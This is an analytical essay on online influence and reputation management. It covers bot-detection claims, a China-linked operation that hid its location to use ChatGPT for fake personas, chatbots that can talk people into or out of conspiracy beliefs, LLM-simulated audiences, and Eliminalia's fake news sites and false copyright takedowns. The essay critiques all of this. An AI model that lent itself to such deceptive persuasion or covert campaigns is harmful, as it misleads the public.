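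Cyabra also blames fake profiles for a fall in the share price. The shares lost 10.5% between 20 and 22 August, about $100 million in market value, while fake activity was at its peak. Cyabra calls this "concrete evidence" of financial damage. But investors could also see real criticism, which was spreading on the same days. Some of the fake profiles were posting about the share price, so the fall may have prompted some of their posts. Cyabra counted 4,452,000 "potential views" of the fake profiles' content but only 3,268 engagements from genuine profiles, or about one for every 1,360 potential views.

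Other price movements that month had more obvious causes. The shares rose as much as 6.3% after Trump, posting under his own name, told the company to restore the logo, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash* (2025). They rose up to 7.4% in early trading after the company did so.

Evidence also suggests that real customers reacted. Modern Restaurant Management's *Why Fake Outrage Is a Real Business Concern* reports that visits fell by roughly double digits from the year before. Fake posts may have influenced some of those customers, and part of the drop may continue an earlier decline. According to Fortune (2025), the chief executive had told investors a year earlier that customer traffic was down 16% from 2019.

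Little of this uncertainty appeared in the coverage. Gizmodo's headline described the outrage as "almost certainly driven by bots", and the article suggested that companies might ignore such episodes. Carter told public relations staff that "about half of that social media outcry was fake", although the same article described the flagged posts as bots or possible bots. A manager who read only these lines might conclude that customers didn't mind the logo.

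### What sellers gain from a high number

A high bot figure is good advertising for PeakMetrics and Cyabra, which both sell what they recommend. The Journal probably would not have been interested in a finding that 3% of the posts were automated. PeakMetrics ends its article by warning that tools which measure only volume and sentiment "are no longer enough", and Cyabra recommends "partnerships with authenticity detection services".

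Sellers can also mislead people with accurate figures. If a seller examines ten disputes and publishes only the one with the most bots, readers will overestimate how often bots matter. PeakMetrics says American Eagle faced similar dynamics over an advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney, but gives no bot share for that dispute. Clients may not press for more detail, since an executive who approved an unpopular logo would probably prefer to hear that the criticism came from bots rather than customers.

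These incentives don't prove that the figures are wrong, and sellers sometimes publish findings that make a threat look smaller. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika tracked opposition to US data centres for a year and concluded that Americans were leading the online conversation. Graphika found two exceptions, a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned US technology companies and a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to earn money.

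### OpenAI and the data centre debate

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a covert campaign against US data centres. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China, and it named their work "Data Center Bandwagon".

OpenAI had better evidence than a bot score because it could see what the operators were doing. They wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, hid their location to get around OpenAI's ban on use from China, and asked for comments in English while posing as Americans. They also asked for comic strips about prices in a capacity auction, in which the company running the grid pays power stations to be available in the future. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results with links to genuine news stories.

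The operators had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which explained how to build believable personas and keep Facebook from noticing that accounts were working together. The reports are strong evidence of deception, but there is weaker evidence about who ordered the campaign. OpenAI thinks the operators probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments, but it doesn't name the company, and outsiders can't read the conversations.

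The campaign reached very few people. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", and Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the debate existed before the campaign. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that this campaign and a second one, which attacked US tariffs, were rated 1 and 2, the lowest levels on a scale of how far an operation spreads.

OpenAI says it published the findings to help companies, governments and the public recognise such operations. It argues that the campaign mattered because of what it revealed about the operators' aims. It also cites a 2022 precedent, in which a Chinese network used fake accounts to attack an Australian company's plan to process rare earths in Texas. This case for publishing is reasonable, since others can learn what to look for from a failed campaign.

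OpenAI also needs data centres, and CyberScoop notes that it "is not a neutral party". That interest doesn't explain why OpenAI would stress that the campaign had failed, so that part of the report is more credible than a claim of great success would have been. OpenAI's choice of subjects is harder to judge, because readers can't tell how hard it has looked for a covert campaign in favour of data centres, which would matter just as much to the public.

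### From 200 accounts to a Chinese campaign

Politicians and investors were blaming China before OpenAI published anything. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, describes how Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of being Chinese "cells" and named people who had worked for them. Both organisations denied it. NPR checked the tax records of one, Alliance for a Better Utah, and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the past decade. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit.

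OpenAI's report gave such accusations some factual basis. On the day it came out, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on opinion about data centres. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, presented the report alongside calls in Congress for inquiries. Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), used "fuel", a stronger verb than OpenAI's evidence supports. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* objected that the finding was convenient for Republicans and for AI developers facing local opposition. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that reports like this would reinforce the narrative of foreign interference whatever they concluded.

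In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy policy. Walker's (2026) headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, was much stronger than the article, in which Walker called opposition to data centres "very real". Berrien placed the 200 accounts "at the center" of the whole operation in *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*.

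The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, checked X's claim. He took the hashtag "capacityauction" from X's screenshots and searched for it in an archive that keeps posts from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report, so the two announcements partly described the same campaign and were not fully independent evidence.

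Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a big technology company with a "vested interest". X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs companies that depend on data centres. But smaller firms have also published on the subject. Alethea, which sells analysis of "narrative risk", supplied the research behind a New York Times article on foreign efforts to inflame the debate.

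Richards accepts Alethea's facts but disputes how it grouped them. Much of its evidence consisted of foreign accounts and state media repeating American journalism, such as thermal images of data centres that the broadcaster PBS had already aired. Alethea told Richards that it hadn't tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest", but it also warned that such activity could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition". Industry groups have used even weaker evidence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that they collected anti-data-centre posts from accounts based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admitted they couldn't say precisely how many posts came from China and its proxies.

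The accusations don't seem to have weakened the opposition much. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the winter. When an interviewer asked Texas governor Greg Abbott whether China was behind the concerns that had led him to freeze construction, he said he had listened to his constituents. But the claim became part of the election for governor in Alabama, where Alabama Daily News reported that the Republican candidate, Tommy Tuberville, blamed "negative propaganda from China" while his opponent proposed a one-year moratorium. The people O'Leary named also had to answer an accusation he couldn't support.

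### Secret lists and shared data

A similar argument followed the 2016 US election. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that showed what some 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. The Alliance linked the accounts to Russian influence efforts but didn't publish the list. Journalists often described the results as the work of "Russian bots", although the Alliance had said some accounts belonged to people who only passed on Russian themes.

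In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about Hamilton 68, a dashboard the Alliance for Securing Democracy ran to track a list of accounts it linked to Russian influence efforts. Twitter staff had worked out which accounts were on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people. The Alliance replied that the press had misread the dashboard. This was partly fair, but readers couldn't judge how serious the mistake was while the list was secret.

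Twitter handled a later case more openly. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes how, in October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks it had removed and linked to China or Iran. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis six days later. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had received no likes. The researchers also discussed the limits of Twitter's attribution and found related activity on Reddit that Twitter couldn't see from its own records.

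DiResta is defending work that led to the observatory's closure, so her account isn't neutral either. But her main distinction, that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", still applies to every case here.

### What others need to check a finding

A percentage of bots is of little use without the search query, the platform, the dates and what was counted. A publisher should also explain how it chose its sample and give the number of both accounts and posts, so that readers can see whether a few busy accounts produced the result. Running the same software on posts from an ordinary week, and from a dispute that nobody suspects of manipulation, would show how unusual the flagged share is.

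Readers also need error rates for accounts like the ones in the dispute. PeakMetrics flagged about 23,000 posts on the first day. Independent reviewers could estimate the share of wrong flags to within about five percentage points by examining 400 of those posts, chosen at random. They would need the accounts' histories and would have to check some unflagged posts to learn what the software had missed. Even careful reviewers would sometimes disagree, and the publisher should report how often.

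Publishers of bot findings should present the evidence for automation, deception and foreign control separately, with a level of confidence for each. A login from China may show where an operator was, but not who paid for the work. Publishers who make claims about reach should count responses from outside the network, since fake accounts often like and repost each other. A claim that fake accounts affected share prices or public opinion needs a comparison with what would probably have happened without them.

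Sellers and platforms have some good reasons not to publish everything. Publishing detailed methods helps bot operators avoid detection, and a public list of suspected bots could expose real people to harassment if they were flagged by mistake. Confidential access for independent researchers, as in Twitter's 2022 release, avoids most of that risk. The researchers should be free to publish if they disagree with the company. They also need the data soon. By the time Linvill's count of 90 posts appeared, politicians and newspapers had already spread the figure of 200,000 accounts.

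## How organisations answer a hostile narrative

Tarrow's directors still have to say something about the fire doors, whatever they decide about the bots. The alert gives them a claim, a post count and a growth rate, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Suppose the safety manager needs three days to find out. Meanwhile, a new story starts to spread that Tarrow is selling soup salvaged from the fire. Tarrow can disprove that story immediately because its records show that it destroyed the stock.

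### Choosing a response

*RESIST 3*, Pamment's guide for UK government communicators, sets three levels of priority for claims. A low-priority claim has limited circulation, and staff should monitor it without intervening. A medium-priority claim is trending and could damage a policy, a department's reputation or a large group of people, so it "requires a response". A high-priority claim poses a significant risk to the public and is likely to attract press attention.

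Monitoring helps with each of Tarrow's options, but it always leaves something for the company to find out elsewhere.

| Response | Useful results from monitoring | What Tarrow has to find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent and keep watching | Slow growth within one community | Whether a reporter is about to publish the story |
| Correct the record | The exact claim and where people are seeing it | Whether the claim is false |
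| Prebunk, or warn people before they meet a false claim | Similar rumours after earlier fires | Which rumours people would find believable |
| Brief journalists | Who is covering the story, and any errors in print | Documents that a reporter can check |
| Pay influencers or advertise | Which communities have seen the claim | Whom those communities trust |
| Report posts to a platform | Threats, copied text or signs of fake accounts | Whether the posts break the platform's rules |
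| Change the policy | The same complaint from unconnected groups | Whether the complaint is justified |

Trust is especially hard to judge from post counts. During a measles outbreak in the West Midlands in 2024, the UK Health Security Agency learned of vaccine rumours among British Pakistani and Somali families by talking to them, and used social listening as a supplement. It made videos with clinicians, and community leaders shared them in WhatsApp groups that monitoring software would not normally cover.

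Advertising reaches more people, but its results are easy to overrate. The UK government's paid campaign during the riots of summer 2024 reached 28.7 million adults in a week. One in eight people who saw an advertisement watched it to the end, compared with one in twelve for a typical government campaign. These figures show that people paid attention, but they don't measure whether the campaign kept anyone away from the riots.

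### When the reply spreads the claim

If 20,000 people have seen the salvaged-soup story and Tarrow's reply reaches 500,000, at least 480,000 people will first hear of the story from Tarrow.

Whether this does harm depends on how many of the new audience of 480,000 believe the story. If 30% of the original 20,000 believed it and the reply changes half of those minds, 3,000 fewer people believe it. If just 1% of the new audience believes it, perhaps because they skimmed the headline, that adds 4,800 believers, and Tarrow would have done better not to reply. The break-even point is 3,000 / 480,000, or about 0.6%.

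The answer changes if the story is growing fast. Suppose it would have reached 400,000 people without a reply from Tarrow, and the same share as before would have believed it, which is 120,000 people. A reply that reached all 400,000 and another 100,000 would leave about 61,000 believers. Tarrow therefore needs to forecast the story's reach as well as count its current audience, and the forecast is less certain.

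Tarrow can also choose a smaller audience. A reply under the original post, or a message to the shops where customers are asking, would reach many of the 20,000 and few other people. Pamment's "counter-narrative" option is to publish the facts without repeating the claim, for example by describing how Tarrow disposes of damaged stock.

### What experiments show about corrections and prebunking

Experiments suggest that a clear correction lowers belief in a false claim by much more than the claim alone raises it. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, with about 2,000 people in each country. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and some saw neither. The false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale,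 while the fact-check lowered it by 0.59. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

People who read both the claim and the correction therefore ended up better informed, on average, than people who saw neither. That makes amplification less worrying for Tarrow, if people read the reply. The experiment showed participants the fact-check, but someone scrolling past Tarrow's post may take in only the words "soup" and "fire".

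Prebunking has smaller effects, but it can prepare people for claims that nobody has made yet. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false choices (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). They ran six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, then showed the videos as advertisements on YouTube and put a test question to 22,632 users. Those who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the technique within a day of watching. The YouTube test didn't measure what people believed or shared, so it doesn't show whether the videos would help them reject a particular rumour.

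The effect also fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 people across five experiments. Written and video warnings could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Reminders helped the effect last longer. A company that warns customers only once, ten months before a fire sets off rumours, is probably wasting its money.

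### Arguing with a chatbot

Conversations with AI have produced larger changes, even in beliefs that people hold firmly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect had not shrunk two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

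The model could respond to each person's own reasons, which a press release can't do. Whether people know they are talking to an AI seems to matter less. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and those conversations worked about as well as the ones in which people knew it was an AI.

The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Among 2,724 Americans, a version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The standard version produced similar results. A further conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

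This means a chatbot's persuasiveness is not evidence that Tarrow's case is sound. If the company told a chatbot to deny that managers had locked the doors, it might convince people before the safety manager had finished checking whether they had. Tarrow would also struggle to get the audience these studies had. The participants agreed to spend several minutes in conversation, and few people boycotting the company will want to do that with its chatbot.

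### A tax rumour and a milk boycott

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used monitoring software to respond to a claim that it had introduced a "side hustle tax" on people who sell second-hand belongings online. According to Pamment, HMRC's team used tools from NewsWhip and Brandwatch to spot a spike in posts, having set alerts for key journalists, newspapers and influencers, and for sudden rises in volume. Staff replied on social media, asked newspapers for corrections, made a video, rewrote the official guidance, and approached influencers on TikTok and Reddit, where HMRC had no accounts. The first post got more than a million views, and later videos got more than 850,000. The financial journalist Martin Lewis shared the material.

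Full Fact's *There's no new tax rule for Vinted, Airbnb and eBay sellers* correctly stated that there was no new tax, and that people who earned more than £1,000 a year from trading had been obliged to tell HMRC since 2017. But from January 2024, platforms had to collect sellers' details and pass them to HMRC if someone sold 30 or more items or earned over €2,000. A seller who worried that HMRC would now learn about their income was therefore right. Full Fact rated the claim as "missing context", which is fairer than calling it false. HMRC's guidance was useful because it explained who had to pay, which a bare denial would not have done.

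The view counts don't show how many people stopped believing in the tax. HMRC could have tested this with a short survey of people who had and hadn't seen the video.

Arla, the dairy company that makes Lurpak butter, faced a boycott in late 2024 after it announced a trial of Bovaer, a feed additive that reduces the methane cows produce. The trial involved about 30 British farms and three supermarket chains. People posted videos of themselves pouring milk down the sink, and some claimed that Bill Gates was behind the project. Arla replied under its own name that Gates had no involvement and that the additive didn't pass into the milk. The Food Standards Agency also said the milk was safe.

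Arla could correct the claim about Gates in a sentence. That correction didn't help shoppers who disliked the additive on principle or wanted to know which cartons came from the trial, because they hadn't made a factual mistake. The safety of the milk also didn't settle every question about the cows. In late 2025, some Danish farmers reported that animals had fallen ill after eating the additive. Software that grouped all these objections into one "Bovaer misinformation" narrative would have led Arla to give the same answer to people with very different concerns.

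### Drafting replies with AI

Language models now write many first drafts. The Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes a tool of the same name, which was open to about 6,500 UK government communicators in October 2025 and ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It has more than 50 ready-made prompts for common tasks and can draw on official guidance. Users reported saving around three hours a week, and 98% called it useful. Communicators remain responsible for what they publish. Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI* says staff have also used Assist to plan for possible national crises.

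Time saved is a reasonable measure for an office tool, but it doesn't show whether the public finds the replies clearer or more convincing. Research on machine-written replies often doesn't measure this either. *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025) compared models with two people of average expertise who answered 40 anti-vaccine tweets. Even small models often did better on factual accuracy and structure. The automatic scores measured how closely the models' text resembled the human replies, so they can't show whether a doubtful parent would change their mind. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) had warned that automation would make large counter-speech campaigns possible before anyone properly understood what makes counter-speech work.

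A model can also rewrite one reply for several audiences. Tarrow might want a version for shoppers about what happened to the damaged stock, one for workers' families about sick pay, and one for investors about insurance. This is harmless if the facts stay the same, but each group may hear only what suits it. For example, investors might read that the doors are "under review" while workers read that they were always open.

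### Testing messages on simulated audiences

Before publishing, Tarrow can test its drafts on an audience simulated by language models. The software gives a model a short description of a person, such as a 39-year-old moderate in Florida with a middling income, and prompts it to predict how that person would answer a question. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions and adds up the answers. This can take minutes and avoids showing bad drafts to real customers.

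The Intercept (2025) reported that a wish list from the US military's Special Operations Command included software for testing influence campaigns on simulated societies. The command wanted machine learning to help it "suppress dissenting arguments" overseas.

Simulated survey answers can be far from real ones. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, surveyed 2,000 US adults and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of them. On 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing each option was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model was most accurate where party loyalty predicts the answer, with an error of 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests. It did badly on personal experience, with an error of 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care. When respondents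 could tick several options, the model never chose one option that 40% of people had picked.

Morris and Leff published the report through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits when simulated respondents perform badly. But academic studies have found similar results. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave models some of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers and asked them to predict others. The models were right 52% of the time, within six points of a conventional program trained on the same population. Their accuracy ranged from 67% on party attitudes to 23% on sovereignty.

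Giving models more detail about each person improves their accuracy less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the humans on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person and their twin was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748 out of 1 on individual accuracy, compared with 0.746 for models given only basic facts such as age and income, and 0.629 for random answers.

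The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The average of n randomly chosen people typically misses by 1/√n standard deviations, so asking roughly eight of them would give a similar error. Tarrow could ask eight of its own staff, but they wouldn't be a random sample of shoppers.

Simulated customers can match survey totals without resembling real individuals. If half of Tarrow's customers love the soup and half distrust the managers, a simulation can match both figures while inventing combinations of views that no real customer holds. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real people were from their nearest simulated counterpart, on a scale where 1 is as close as another sample of real people would be. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two US surveys. A crude program that drew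 each answer separately from the human totals did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, though it had the advantage of seeing those totals. Stronger models and longer prompts closed some of the gap.

### Predicting which message will work

A communications team may only need to know which of two drafts would work better, not what everyone thinks, and here the results are more encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 US survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, matching or exceeding that of human forecasters. The later published version found that the model consistently overestimated the size of the effects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that simulated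 participants moved in the same direction as real ones in three foreign-policy experiments, and that the simulations could be informative even when they misjudged the size of an effect.

The size of a message's effect matters if the message costs money or might backfire. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used LLMs to simulate the effects of 11 climate messages that researchers had tested on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models missed the real effects by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points on average, while simple regressions fitted to human data missed by 4.3 to 4.4. With an error of 9 points, a message that raises support by 3 points could appear to raise it by 12 or cut it by 6.

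They also found that the prompt that produced the most realistic individual answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. In one model's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A seller can therefore show a client a convincing imitation of the client's customers that is useless for choosing between messages. Beliefs and actions were also much more closely linked in the models' answers than in people's. The correlation between climate belief and action was only 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in one model's answers. Tarrow's simulated shoppers might likewise return to buying its soup more readily than real shoppers would after forgiving the company.

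Li and Ji used small, older models, so today's best would probably do better. But a weaker model trained on the right data can still beat a stronger one. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested models on 2,892 pairs of headlines that a news site had tried out on readers between October 2014 and April 2015. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the headline that got more clicks 72.1% of the time, slightly worse than a simple text classifier. A much smaller model was right 53.7% of the time before training on click records and 86.5% afterwards. Before that training, it favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks.

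Clicks don't measure trust, and an alarming headline about Tarrow might attract many of them. Still, the study suggests that a firm with records of how people responded to earlier messages should use them, and not just ask a general model to play the customer. Simulation is a cheap way to discard weak drafts. Tarrow should then test the remaining two or three on real people, especially if one denies something that could turn out to be true.

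### Logically's "countermeasures"

Some monitoring firms also offer to respond to the narratives they track. The Hill's *Startup bets on artificial intelligence to counter misinformation* reported that Logically, which also monitored online speech for the British government, launched a platform to help governments and charities identify and counter misinformation.

*British AI Firm Helped Censor Activists and Journalists* (Fang, 2024) reports that Logically used what it called "countermeasures" to dispute problematic posts or get them removed. In a disclosure, the company said it was experimenting with language models to "generate effective counter speech outputs" for content moderation and fact-checking. Fang interprets this as bots that argue with people in real time. The wording could also describe a tool that drafts replies for a human fact-checker, and it refers to an experiment, not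 a working service. Logically didn't respond to Fang's requests for comment.

The evidence about removals is firmer. In a proposal to Oregon for the 2022 elections, Logically offered "unlimited takedown attempts" and said platforms gave it preferred status. It would check claims against a "single source of truth database" that relied on government data. It also proposed to act on "malinformation", the trade's term for true information used misleadingly. Oregon's Secretary of State said the office had "no authority, ability, or desire to censor speech". The proposal describes what Logically was selling but doesn't show how many posts anyone removed.

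Using government data to correct a false polling date makes sense, because the state sets the date. It works much less well when the dispute is over whether the government's own figures or policies are right.

Logically also had several roles at once. It worked for Canadian law enforcement during the truckers' protests of 2022, while its staff told the Financial Times and Vice that conspiracy theorists were involved in or excited by the movement. According to Fang, neither outlet told readers about the police work. Logically also fact-checked posts for Meta, which reduced the distribution of those it rated false. The same company could therefore write a monitoring report on a person, criticise them in the press and rate their posts false, which would reduce their audience. Fang is hostile to Logically and selects cases accordingly, but the conflict of interest would exist even if every rating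 were correct.

### Answering quickly without burying criticism

The aftermath of the Southport stabbings in July 2024 is the best argument for responding quickly. False claims about the attacker spread online, and almost four million users saw one post on X. Within five days there was unrest in ten British cities, so an official who waited a week for a perfect assessment would have responded too late to be useful. Delay can also do harm in less violent cases, because reporters write their stories in the first few hours and may not return to correct them.

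Critics say that the same process can treat any damaging statement as an attack. Ed Diehl, an Oregon state representative, accused Logically of flagging true information as false and promoting "counter-narratives" against legitimate debate. In one example from Fang, Logically's fact-checkers accepted that a British news site had quoted official Covid figures correctly, but still called its article misleading for suggesting that vaccines didn't work. The site's editor replied that the article never argued that.

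Pamment's framework is meant to prevent this. Under it, staff should leave opinions alone, avoid becoming an "arbiter of truth", and never censor or undermine genuinely held beliefs. It also recommends monitoring keywords and hashtags rather than individuals. But damage to a department's reputation is enough to put a trending claim in the medium category, which requires a response, and accurate criticism can do more damage than a rumour. The word "malinformation" adds to the problem because officials can use it to group a true statement with false ones based on the conclusion people might draw from it.

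Replying to a post openly is much less dangerous than having it removed. If HMRC had been wrong about the side hustle tax, Martin Lewis or Full Fact could have said so in public, and people could have compared the arguments. Someone whose post disappears after a private referral may not know whom to argue with. A fast reply is therefore easier to defend than a fast takedown, unless the post contains a threat or is likely to get someone hurt before anyone can answer it.

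Tarrow can publish its stock records on the first day, because the salvaged-soup story is false and the company can prove it. That day, it can honestly say only that it is checking the fire doors, who is doing the checking and when it will publish the result. It should leave the worker's video alone. If the safety manager finds that the doors were locked, Tarrow needs to unlock the fire doors in its other factories before it spends anything on advertising.

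## Managing reputation in search results and chatbot answers

A month after the fire at Tarrow Foods, the fictional soup maker, people have mostly stopped posting about it. But a shopper, job applicant or bank that looks the company up still finds reports of the locked doors, because three of the ten links on the first page of results are about the fire. To change what they find, Tarrow can publish pages that rank above the old ones, ask others to remove them, or edit a page people already trust, such as its Wikipedia article.

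Publishing new pages to push down old ones, which reputation managers call suppression, works because few people look past the first page of results. If enough new pages rank above the fire stories, most people won't see those stories, even though nobody has deleted them.

Removal requests usually rely on copyright or privacy law. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can tell a website or its hosting company to take down a copy, and can sue if they refuse. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, with exceptions that protect journalism. Neither law covers an accurate news report that is merely embarrassing.

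Each method has an honest version and a deceptive one.

| Method | Lawful and open | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| New pages | Tarrow publishes its inspection results under its own name | An agency sets up a fake local newspaper that praises Tarrow |
| Copyright notice | Tarrow asks a site to remove photographs that Tarrow owns | Someone copies a reporter's article, backdates the copy and accuses the reporter of theft |
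| Privacy request | A manager asks a search engine to drop a page showing their home address | Someone posing as an EU official demands that a newspaper delete a story |
| Wikipedia | An employee discloses the job and proposes a correction for volunteers to check | A paid editor poses as a volunteer and removes criticism |

### Eliminalia

Dídac Sánchez founded the Spanish company Eliminalia in 2013. According to The Local, the company promised clients "We eliminate your past" and said it used legal methods on behalf of victims of unjustified attacks. In February 2023, journalists from several countries published an investigation based on nearly 50,000 internal documents leaked to Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) describes about 1,500 current and former clients in 50 countries, including convicted criminals and people accused of corruption. Between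 2015 and 2021, the firm deleted, altered or hid the work of hundreds of journalists, bloggers and newsrooms.

A Mexican union leader paid €110,000 and asked for the removal of roughly 300 articles, about €370 per article. The businessman Ricardo Orrantia paid more than €12,000 and listed 13 articles for removal. One was by Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at the small Mexican outlet Página 66, who had investigated a video surveillance company in Orrantia's group.

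By the reporter's account, people claiming to be lawyers contacted him every week from August 2018 and asked him to take the article down. Later he got an email citing the GDPR and signed by the "Compliance Department" of the European Union. He didn't remove the article. Someone then posted a copy of it on another site, with a false author and an earlier date, and filed a copyright claim with Digital Ocean, the US company that hosted Página 66. Digital Ocean told him to remove the article or lose the whole site. His appeal failed and he couldn't afford to go to court in Arizona, so he took the article down. The man named as author on the copy told Forbidden Stories that someone had used his name without his consent.

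False copyright claims succeeded in removing articles partly because a copyright owner can sue a hosting company that rejects a valid claim, while a company that accepts a false one risks little more than upsetting a customer. A researcher at Lumen, a database of takedown requests, found more than 300 articles that had disappeared after false copyright claims.

When Eliminalia couldn't delete an article, it tried to push it down in search results. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts independent media, identified 622 fake news sites with names such as London Uncensored and Taiwan Times. They carried 3,350 articles naming Eliminalia's clients, usually in flattering terms. Some articles gave a client's name to an invented person. For a time, a search for a pilot accused of working with drug cartels brought up stories about a chihuahua expert with his name. The charges against the pilot later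 collapsed, so he had a fair reason to want the old reports made less prominent, but people who searched for him found invented stories instead of news that the case was over.

To make the fake sites look popular, an account posted more than 2 million links on a student message board at a Massachusetts college. The links appeared to lead to respectable sites such as NASA's but redirected visitors to the fake ones. Google said such links don't guarantee a better ranking.

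An offshore company called Communication Media Group had set up the sites. Qurium (2023) traced them to Eliminalia through shared technical infrastructure and a public ownership record. In January 2023 the record for one site showed, apparently by mistake, the name of the director of Eliminalia's Ukrainian company. That record alone can't prove who ran all 622 sites, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

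Eliminalia declined to comment. Its French lawyers complained about the one-week deadline, called the questions biased and said many of them concerned business secrets. The reporters gave them another week but heard nothing more. By the time they published, the sign at the firm's Barcelona office read "Idata Protection".

### Paid edits to Wikipedia

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in January that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had hired a middleman to edit Wikipedia for its clients. Portland had been caught editing the site before, and using a middleman kept its name out of the record. According to The Jerusalem Post, Portland won a contract in 2013 to manage Qatar's image before the 2022 World Cup. Some of the edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to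 the Bureau.

U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* describes similar work for AGRA, an African farming initiative. The edits removed criticism and independent evaluations of its performance. The investigation found a network of 26 "sockpuppets", accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several. Wikipedia banned the network on suspicion of paid editing and reversed the changes. Wikipedia's terms allow paid editing only if the editor discloses it, and failing to do so also breaks the British PR profession's code of conduct.

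In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that small edits "punch above their weight" because they are hardly noticeable. If an editor deletes a critical evaluation, every remaining sentence can still be true, and readers can't tell that anything is missing. Adding a falsehood is harder, since other editors can ask for a source. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which ran the investigation, defended Wikipedia on this point in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, after an account on X used its story for a tirade.

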